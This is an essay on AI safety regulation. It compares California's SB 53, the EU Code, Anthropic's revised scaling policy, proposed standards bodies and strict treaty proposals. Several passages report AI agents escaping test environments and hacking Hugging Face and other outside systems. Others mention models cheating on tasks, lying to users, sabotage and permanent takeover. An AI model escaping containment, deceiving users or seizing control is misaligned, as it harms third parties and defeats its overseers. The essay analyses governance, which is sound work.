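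Developer A probably complies with SB 53. It has published its threshold, kept to it, and reported the trial result and that it used no outside testers. The law requires a developer to describe its approach to thresholds and safeguards but does not specify how good the approach must be. The attorney general could argue that such a policy doesn't "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risk, as the law's definition of a framework requires, but that argument would be hard to win unless the policy was nearly empty.

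Suppose Developer C keeps the twofold threshold but once releases a model a week before its filters are ready. It has broken its own framework and could be fined up to $1 million, even though it is more careful than Developer A. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to promise little. But publication gives them a reason to promise more, because journalists, customers and the people who compile scorecards can see that Developer A's threshold is five times as high as Developer C's.

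Developer A would have more trouble under the EU's Code because it would have to justify the tenfold threshold. Assuming 100 attackers a year, as before, a model just under the new threshold would add almost 9 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an epidemic. Developer A's risk threshold had been 1 in 10,000.

The Code's safety margin might not be enough to reveal the problem. Even if the trial underestimated the effect by a factor of three, the model would make novices seven and a half times as likely to succeed, which is still below the threshold of ten. The AI Office would have to challenge the threshold itself. It could ask why Developer A now accepts nine times as much risk, why its framework has fallen behind its competitors' and why no outsider tested the model.

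The Code also requires developers to assess regularly whether their framework is adequate and whether they are following it. Developer A follows its framework perfectly but would struggle to show that the framework is adequate.

Even so, the AI Office might not win the argument. Developer A could reply that far fewer than 100 people a year want to start an epidemic, and there is no official number to check this against. The Code also doesn't require the AI Office to approve a model before release. A developer must submit its justification only by the time the model goes on the market, and can sometimes submit the rest of its report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office could therefore often object to a weak policy only after the model was in use.

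### New York, Illinois and the White House

New York and Illinois have adopted laws that SB 53 inspired. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. A company like Developer A would pass if the auditor only checks whether it followed its framework, but might not if the auditor judges the framework itself.

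The federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. In September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment, as with the Seoul commitments.

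### What a court would have to decide about OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack in which the company's AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a statement titled *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office alleged that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public".

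Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The office also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, while assuring the public that such tests were strictly controlled. No court has tested these allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

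OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta's two claims rest on general laws that long predate frontier AI. One is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by deceiving the public about its safety. To decide whether OpenAI's statements were deceptive, a court would compare them with what the company did and ask whether they were likely to mislead people. It would not have to decide how safe OpenAI should have been. The claim resembles SB 53 in this respect, since a company that promised less could be held to less.

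The other claim, that OpenAI created a public nuisance, does require a judgment about safety. California courts generally ask whether the conduct interfered substantially and unreasonably with the public's rights, weighing the seriousness of the harm against the usefulness of the conduct. This test is closer to the British weighing of costs and benefits than to a numerical limit. OpenAI could point out that its competitors have similar problems, which would be relevant but shouldn't settle the matter, because a whole industry can be careless. The court would also have to consider what OpenAI knew about its test environment and what better containment would have cost.

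Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. If he wins, the court could set safety requirements that the legislature left out of SB 53. But those requirements would bind only OpenAI, and a settlement might leave no ruling on what other developers owe the public.

The suit also matters for a company like Developer A because SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, so faithfully following a weak policy is not a defence to a nuisance claim. A court might find the tenfold threshold unreasonable, though probably only after something had gone wrong.

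### Does disclosure have to come first?

The usual objection to laws like SB 53 is that they let companies set their own standard. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said that "no industry gets to police itself" and complained that AI companies now write their own rules. The case of Developer A shows that the objection is sound, at least for SB 53.

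The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, gave the main reply in November 2026, about a year after SB 53 passed. Its report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), advises California on how to carry out the law and does not measure how well companies have obeyed it. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is a way to collect evidence for better rules later. Companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims.

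Singer and colleagues do not think SB 53 is enough. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the reports, so they have seen the problem from different positions but also have an interest in how California carries out the law.

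I think their reply works for questions that nobody can answer yet, such as exactly how much a model may help a novice before its developer must stop. It works less well for familiar precautions. Stelling and colleagues found that AI companies could greatly improve their governance just by copying each other. Other industries have used outside audits for decades, so California did not need another year of evidence to require one.

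The argument also depends on a second step, in which someone assesses whether the published frameworks are good enough. SB 53 doesn't require any official to do this. State officials must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers.

It is also unclear whether disclosure is producing the evidence. In his complaint, filed more than ten months after the law took effect, Bonta says that the extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been transparent. OpenAI would dispute that, but if he is right, disclosure is not yet providing what its defenders expect from it. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish annual summaries of the incidents it reviews until January 2027, and those summaries will not name the companies.

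### The bills before Congress

Congress had passed no federal AI law when CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* appeared in October 2026, and the main proposals were still pending in December. Several would go beyond disclosure and let the government stop a model.

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July, is the furthest along of the disclosure-and-audit bills. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes its requirements, which vary with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to a survey of the bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects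 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Other proposals range from a general duty of care in a Senate draft (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026) to a licensing system proposed by Representative Pramila Jayapal. Her plan would require developers to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in government facilities and get federal approval before release (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

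| Proposal | Main requirement | When the government could stop a model | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Frameworks, audits and incident reports | If it poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced; a co-author is rewriting it |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Frameworks, incident reports and outside checks | If it poses a serious and immediate danger | Outline |
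| Senate draft | Duty of care | If it is unsafe | Draft reported in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut systems down | When it causes certain catastrophic incidents | Sponsor plans to push for it |
| National AI Charter Act | Charter to operate, tests of high-risk systems | Before release, by withholding approval | Framework |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No release of superintelligence | Advanced development pauses until a new safety agency exists | Introduced in both houses |

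An emergency power would do little about Developer A, whose model adds about 1.5 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an epidemic. That is more than the company once tolerated, but hardly an imminent catastrophe. A duty of care would apply more easily, since a court could find the tenfold threshold careless even though Developer A had followed its policy. Jayapal's plan comes closest to a strict standard because the developer has to demonstrate safety first, though its strictness in practice would depend on what the government accepted as a demonstration.

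The bills also differ on whether federal rules should replace state laws such as SB 53. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted uniform national standards. Jacobs and her colleagues would let states go further. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is now revising it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would also add audits and disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

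Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January has to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, but most bills need 60 votes there to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

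## What does a moderate standard ask for, and why do its defenders think it suffices?

SB 53 and the EU's Code leave much of a safety framework's content to the company that writes it. Defenders of a moderate standard have more definite ideas about what a framework should contain, and companies and governments have already endorsed most of these ideas.

### A checklist

The questions below draw on the Seoul commitments, the laws and two other texts. One is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The other, called the Paris text here, is a joint text that Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and three other companies backed at a meeting convened by the French president on 9 November. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) describes the Paris text.

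1. Threat models: has the developer described how its model could cause a catastrophe? The Seoul signatories promised examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. Anthropic must state which threat models it assesses and how it chose them.
2. Tests: does the developer test for those dangers? Under the Paris text, evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control.
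3. Matching safeguards: do stronger safeguards take effect when a model crosses a capability threshold, and does the developer hold the model back if they aren't ready? The Seoul signatories promised both.
4. Security: how hard would it be to steal the model's weights? The Seoul signatories promised robust controls for unreleased weights, and SB 53 makes large developers describe theirs.
5. Incident reporting: does the developer tell the authorities when something goes wrong? SB 53 and the EU's Code require it, and the Paris text supports better reporting.
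6. Outside review: can someone independent check the developer's claims? The companies that signed the White House accord accepted outside auditors, and the Paris text supports independent assessments.
7. A person who can stop a release: who is it? Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves decisions about developing and releasing models. OpenAI has proposed giving several executives a veto.

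The invented Developer A would fail the requirement for outside review under its weakened policy, and arguably the requirement for matching safeguards. It could pass if it had its original threshold, working filters and an auditor.

The endorsements are weaker than they look. The French government's announcement of the Paris text gave no timetable or penalties. Anthropic aims for regular outside review of its Risk Reports, the public assessments it issues every three to six months, but requires a review only in certain cases. One is when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out so much that readers can't judge the risk. Another is when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one.

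### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the first safety frameworks in 2023, explained the reasoning behind them in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if they are not.

His main example is a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, who wants to build a chemical or biological weapon. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't meet both conditions shouldn't keep the model, so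 it would probably have to pause development when it expected to reach the threshold soon.

The 10% figure is only an illustration, but it shows why the developer has to act early. If 100 people a year made a serious attempt, as in the earlier calculations for Developer A, an unguarded model just below the threshold would allow almost ten successful attacks a year. To address this, Karnofsky proposes a buffer like the one in the British guidance.

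Such a commitment appeals mainly because people can accept it without agreeing on whether the danger is near. Someone who expects a dangerous model next year gets safeguards soon, while someone who expects it in 30 years, or never, has to accept little more than some testing in the meantime. A company can also use the commitment to work out which tests to design and which security staff to hire before it needs them.

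Karnofsky also wanted to prepare for regulation. Companies would try out tests and safeguards to learn which were practical, and governments could then require those. He thought this might be possible after about two years. That prediction has come partly true in California and the EU, although companies there still decide which AI capabilities trigger safeguards and what those safeguards are.

He doubted that voluntary promises would stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and thought governments should regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves. He also thought if-then commitments were a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. He suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause releasing a developer if a competitor without such commitments was close to building a more capable model.

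### What Anthropic promises alone

Anthropic's original policy was a demanding if-then commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table summarises both as they stood in July.

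| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its current filters, access controls and security | Show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new types | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Show the same for well-funded teams, probably with much stronger security |
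| Being able to sabotage organisations that rely heavily on AI | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk | Show that AI systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely |
| Automating AI research | Research better security, log all critical development work, test alignment and publish reports with outside review | Show that states, company insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

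In each case "show" means making a strong argument, similar to a safety case. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage, though it doesn't guarantee this. It makes no such prediction about new types of weapons, and says it can't guarantee the safety of AI that automates research on its own. So by its own account, Anthropic may be promising less than safety requires.

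The policy also includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals on which Anthropic grades its own progress. The company says these goals are not hard commitments, but that it will try not to lower them just because it can't reach them. About once a year it will pay an outsider to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether the results were safe.

### How the promise to pause changed

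Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. In the current version, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

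Neither promise applies if Developer B has an equally capable model and weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. In April, it added the point about pausing in other cases in version 3.1, and described that version's changes as mostly clarifications.

### The reasons for the change

Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that the evidence had proved ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. An extensive laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, partly because such trials are slow. The second was that governments had moved slowly on safety and shifted their attention to competitiveness. The third was that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. RAND,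 a research organisation, has described a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and says it is not currently possible.

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, gave further reasons in a personal capacity. Under the old policy, concluding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a very damaging pause, so staff felt great pressure not to conclude that. He didn't think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He also thought that goals motivate people best when they are difficult but achievable, and that some of the old policy's goals could not be met without pausing for years.

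He objected to a developer pausing alone because it would probably look like a false alarm. The developer might be unable for a long time to show that its models are safe or to convince anyone else that they are dangerous. He did not believe that a voluntary policy would make any frontier company pause for long, and thought it better to admit this.

The point about pressure is good, because a rule that punishes honest findings will produce fewer of them. But Anthropic could also have kept its promise to pause and reduced the pressure by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky replies, in part, that qualified reviewers without any ties to Anthropic are hard to find, and that a reviewer with access to secret information could do great damage by judging unfairly.

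Like the reviewers for the AI Safety Index, one person who replied to Karnofsky criticized the change. This person had expected Anthropic to weaken its promises, and was more disappointed that Karnofsky seemed to avoid responsibility for getting better regulation.

### The argument from less careful rivals

The change rests on an argument that is central to the defence of a moderate standard:

1. The danger to the public comes from all developers together.
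2. If a careful developer stops alone, its competitors continue and may attract its customers and staff.
3. The developers with the weakest safeguards then set the pace, while the careful one loses its ability to study the most advanced models and influence how others build them.
4. Stopping alone can therefore increase the total risk.
5. So a careful developer should ask whether continuing lowers the total risk, rather than whether its own model meets a fixed limit.

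Suppose Developer A adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and Developer B adds 9 in 10,000, for a total of 10 in 10,000. If Developer A stops and Developer B becomes more reckless as a result, so that its share rises to 12 in 10,000, the public is worse off. But if Developer B's share rises only to 9.5 in 10,000, stopping was the right choice. The argument for Developer A continuing therefore works only if its presence lowers Developer B's risk by more than Developer A adds.

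There is some evidence of such influence. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies later added similar filters for questions about biological weapons. But a careful company at the frontier gives its competitors a stronger model to beat, which may push them to hurry. Whether the good influence outweighs this pressure is the hardest part of the argument to check, and a company that wants to continue has an obvious reason to think it does.

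Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only what one company should do. Karnofsky has never believed that voluntary frameworks could make the risk from AI very low. He wants companies to get as much safety as they can for a given burden on the business, because he fears that burdensome rules with small benefits will lead to box-ticking and a backlash against safety in general. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety argument is adequate. Both think society needs more than the moderate standard, but they defend it as the most a single company can usefully promise.

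### Does the argument excuse any level of risk?

If only the total risk matters, Developer A could run a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe each year and still justify continuing, as long as the total would be higher without it. The argument includes no point at which Developer A must stop.

Anthropic has rules meant to keep the argument from becoming an easy excuse. In its Risk Reports, it must estimate the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and say so if that risk is significant, even if competitors are just as dangerous. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic justifies continuing partly by comparing itself with competitors, it must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

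These rules would let outsiders see that the company was taking a large risk, but they wouldn't limit that risk, since the board could still approve a risk of 1 in 100. Defenders can reply that a limit protects nobody if only one company obeys it and the others become more dangerous as a result. That is true in the case where Developer B adds 12 in 10,000 to the risk, but it is a reason to limit both companies rather than neither.

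### Do commitments last?

A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company most wants to withdraw the promise. Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching the highest thresholds, so nobody knows whether it would have paused.

Karnofsky thinks the timing counts in the company's favour. If Anthropic had dropped the promise at the last moment, other companies would have concluded that they could abandon a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Anthropic instead spent about a year on the revision and explained it. Karnofsky also warns that a company that can't change its rules may end up following bad ones. He credits the old policy with getting Anthropic to build filters against weapons-related requests, a project that needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities.

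The filters are good evidence that a public commitment can get a company to do difficult work, but weaker evidence that a company would give up its lead, since Anthropic says it added them at a reasonable cost.

It can also be hard to tell whether a change to a standard corrects it or weakens it. One way for a model to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is to help double the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross it this way if the overall pace stayed constant or slowed, even if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. It explained that the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing progress, and that a constant pace could simply continue. The explanation is reasonable, but the threshold also determines when the promises to delay apply and when some outside reviews become mandatory, so the clarification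 makes both less likely to take effect.

### What if every company reasons this way?

Developer B may also consider itself the careful one because it compares itself with Developer C. They may then all continue, even if they would all prefer to stop together.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is a partial answer. If two developers both made it and both had strong safeguards, neither could let its own fall behind. But if both had weak safeguards, neither promise would apply and both could carry on. Such promises can therefore help preserve a safe situation but can't create one. Karnofsky expects them to have little effect either way, because a company rarely knows enough about its competitors' safeguards. He also doubts that every company would like to stop, since some that are slightly behind would treat a leader's pause as an opportunity.

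A body with authority over all the developers could solve this problem. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American brokers under government supervision. According to The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*, the industry would provide most of the funding, and developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test the models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could offer a model in the United States only if it passed them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

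TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Hassabis wanted most of the board to be independent and the body to be operating by the end of the year. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded favourably. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with the direction but had argued for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation.

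The proposal would cover foreign and openly downloadable models too, but ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questioned why foreign companies would submit to an American body. Hassabis offered only one incentive, access to the American market. That might persuade a company that sells there, but it would matter little to a Chinese developer that releases its weights for anyone to download.

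In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of an AI standards body, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two weeks later Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, described reports that the companies, which had first wanted federal oversight, now planned a body of their own. By mid-October the White House and several companies had also released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a step toward self-regulation but thought it left important questions open.

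Some defenders of independent standards would prefer to limit the government's role. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits, not a regulator under White House control. But a body that the largest companies design and pay for might approve their existing practices or set rules that only they can afford to follow. When Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests. He worried that coordination could entrench the few companies already at the frontier (Fladgate, *AI Round-Up*, 2026).

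## What does a strict standard ask for, and why do its defenders reject less?

Under a moderate standard, a developer may keep building more capable models until someone shows that the danger is too great. Defenders of a strict standard want the developer to show that the danger is low before it continues. They mostly agree with the moderates that one careful company would achieve little by stopping alone, so they want governments to make every developer stop.

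### What the proposals would forbid

The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The more than 71,000 signatories want a ban on developing it until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed safely and keep the system under control, and strong public support for going ahead. The ban would not apply to today's models, but the statement gives no way to tell when a company has moved from building a better model to building superintelligence.

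The Future of Life Institute had been more specific eight months earlier. Its *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) sorts AI systems by whether they are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Before releasing a system with one of these traits, a developer would need to pass a safety audit. For a system with two, regulators would need to approve an estimate that the risk of major harm is below a set level. For a system with all three, the developer would need approval of its safety plan before training, and then a mathematical proof that people can control the system. Nobody could train any system using more than 10^27 computing operations until countries agreed to lift that cap.

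In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute classed OpenAI's o3 model as having two of the three traits, because it was general and intelligent but not very autonomous. GPT-6.2 Astra, which typically worked for 15 hours to take over AISI's simulated network, probably has all three. Under these rules OpenAI could not release it without a proof of control, and nobody has produced one for a model of this kind.

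The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, would stop developers much sooner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI, contains a draft treaty that would ban training with more than 10^24 operations. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. Developers would need approval to train with more than 10^22. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both from 2025, took four to five times the 10^24 limit to train. People could still use existing models and build specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars.

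MIRI's treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues say banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think this ban is necessary because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year. The treaty would let people keep up to 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. If each chip did about 10^15 useful operations a second, the 16 would need about two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. After four more years of algorithmic progress at that rate, they could train an equally capable model in about nine days.

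*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Government bodies such as AISI would set a computing threshold and test each model above it during development. The treaty would ban nothing in advance, but member countries would have to make a developer pause if these bodies found the risk unacceptable. The earlier treaty proposals reviewed in the paper start regulating at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations.

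| Proposal | What it forbids | What would lift the ban | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by the Future of Life Institute | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not stated |
| Tiers by the Future of Life Institute | Releasing highly autonomous, general and intelligent AI without proof of control; training above 10^27 operations | The proof; for the cap, an international agreement | National regulators; for the cap, the countries that agree |
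| MIRI treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | Years of success in alignment research, agreed methods and strong controls | A council led by the United States and China |
| Conditional treaty by Scholefield and colleagues | Continuing with a model whose risk is unacceptable | Evidence that the risk is acceptable | A network of government AI safety institutes |

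### The scientists' letter of October 2026

In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for something more limited in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They wrote it after several organisations disclosed that their AI models had escaped poorly isolated environments and broken into outsiders' systems.

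The scientists put containment first. They want anyone who develops, tests or deploys a model with hacking abilities to isolate it securely, initially by disconnecting it from the internet. They also want an international body to set standards for safely giving such models more access. Organisations would have to report containment failures to this body, which would keep a register of them and eventually make them public.

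*Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, a Reuters story published by CNA, reported that the scientists wanted independent oversight and considered voluntary commitments insufficient. The letter itself is milder, since its signatories propose an outside body that sets standards and records failures but do not ask that it inspect companies or block a model.

The letter is also much milder than a halt. A developer could train a model of any size and ability offline, then connect it to the internet under agreed safeguards. Like MIRI, the signatories worry that nobody can reliably predict what a model will do, but they would limit what unpredictable models can reach rather than ask developers to stop building them. Still, a company can hardly sell a disconnected model online, so the letter, taken literally, could delay the release of the best hacking models until the new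 body had agreed on its standards.

### Why the developer should have to prove safety

The stricter proposals rest on an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Some AI disasters might be permanent. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive wars, mass unemployment or terrorism made worse by AI. They don't think it could recover from AI systems capable of taking control for good.
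2. People usually make technology safe by learning from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause and regulators change the rules. Nobody could do this after a disaster that ended human control.
3. Developers would therefore have to get the first such system right, but they can't yet check what it is trying to do. Training sets billions of numbers inside a model, and researchers mostly can't read its aims from them. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence if the model is abler than its makers and knows it is being tested.
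4. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so developers who wait for a clear warning may stop too late.
5. The developer should therefore have to show that a more capable system is safe before building it, and any serious doubt should count against the developer.

The third step is the most contested. A moderate would say that developers can learn from weaker models, whose failures they can survive, and improve their methods with each generation. Scher and colleagues reply that the hardest problems will probably appear only once a system is strong enough that people could not recover from a mistake. They add that developers have yet to solve problems that are much easier, since users still get around models' safeguards and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users.

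That is good evidence that current methods are unreliable. It doesn't show that they will fail at the critical moment, but this argument requires only that nobody can show they won't.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. When Anthropic found its own evidence on biological risk ambiguous, it added safeguards and continued development. A strict regulator would have made it stop until it could show that the risk was low.

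Even people who favour regulation disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Luca Righetti, who assumes that governments will have to prove a model dangerous, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. Righetti therefore recommends tests that would convince almost anyone, such as a trial of whether non-experts can make a biological weapon. He points out that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well isn't necessarily dangerous. Under his approach, a developer whose model did well on such a test could continue, whereas Miotti and Wasil would still want evidence of safety.

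The usual precedent for the strict rule is medicine. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)* (2023) modelled its approvals on those of the American drug regulator, which requires a company to demonstrate that a drug is safe. It contrasted this with Anthropic's original policy, which let development continue as long as the company itself considered it safe. The comparison with drugs is fair about who must supply the evidence, but a drug company can first test a new pill on a few volunteers. Defenders of the strict rule argue that there is no equivalent small, safe trial for a system able to escape human control.

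### Why MIRI thinks no scaling is responsible

MIRI applies this argument to every frontier developer, including the most careful. Its president reviewed the safety policies that leading companies had given the British government before the 2023 summit, and concluded that nobody was scaling frontier AI responsibly. He thought any technical work that hastened smarter-than-human AI carried an unacceptable risk, and he would have given every company an F. He still considered Anthropic's policy the best of them and thought it was useful for companies to say when they would pause.

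His main complaint was that companies planned to build larger models unless a test gave them a reason to stop. He wanted them not to build larger models unless they had a very good reason to. He also asked what would happen if the leading companies found that they couldn't continue safely while small research groups were close behind. Neither careful tests at one company nor a promise to pause resolves that problem.

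Scher and colleagues also reject some companies' plan to use AI systems to solve the alignment problem, calling reliance on it "an irresponsible gamble". They concede that the plan might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now. But they warn that early systems might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones might be dangerous before they had solved it.

Defenders of a strict standard often argue from a 10% chance of extinction, which they say no other field would accept. Experts disagree about that figure. In a 2023 survey that the defenders cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most gave a lower figure or none. But even a 1% risk would support the case for a strict standard, because it would be far above what regulators accept in other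 industries.

### Could any evidence be enough?

Critics object that the proof these proposals demand may be impossible to get, in which case a conditional ban would in effect be permanent. Whether they are right depends partly on what evidence would satisfy each proposal.

The scientists' letter is the easiest to satisfy. A developer can let skilled attackers, human or AI, try to break out of its test environment, and an international body can set the standard the environment has to meet. Passing would show that the environment holds against those attackers, though a more capable model might still escape.

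Under the conditional treaty, testing bodies could also accept evidence that developers already know how to produce. Scholefield and colleagues would let these bodies demand a safety case showing that risks are below quantified levels, supported by tests and audits of security and management. They acknowledge that tests can't currently certify a system as safe. They also report that even Miotti and Wasil would settle for broader risk assessments, because the two think developers can't in practice prove that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions.

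The draft treaty is unclear about what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. It says the testing bodies "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, but it requires countries to pause development only if those bodies determine that the risk is unacceptable. If AISI studies Developer A's new model and can't decide, Developer A fails under the first rule but may continue under the second. The treaty's standard is therefore strict if the first rule applies and moderate if the second does.

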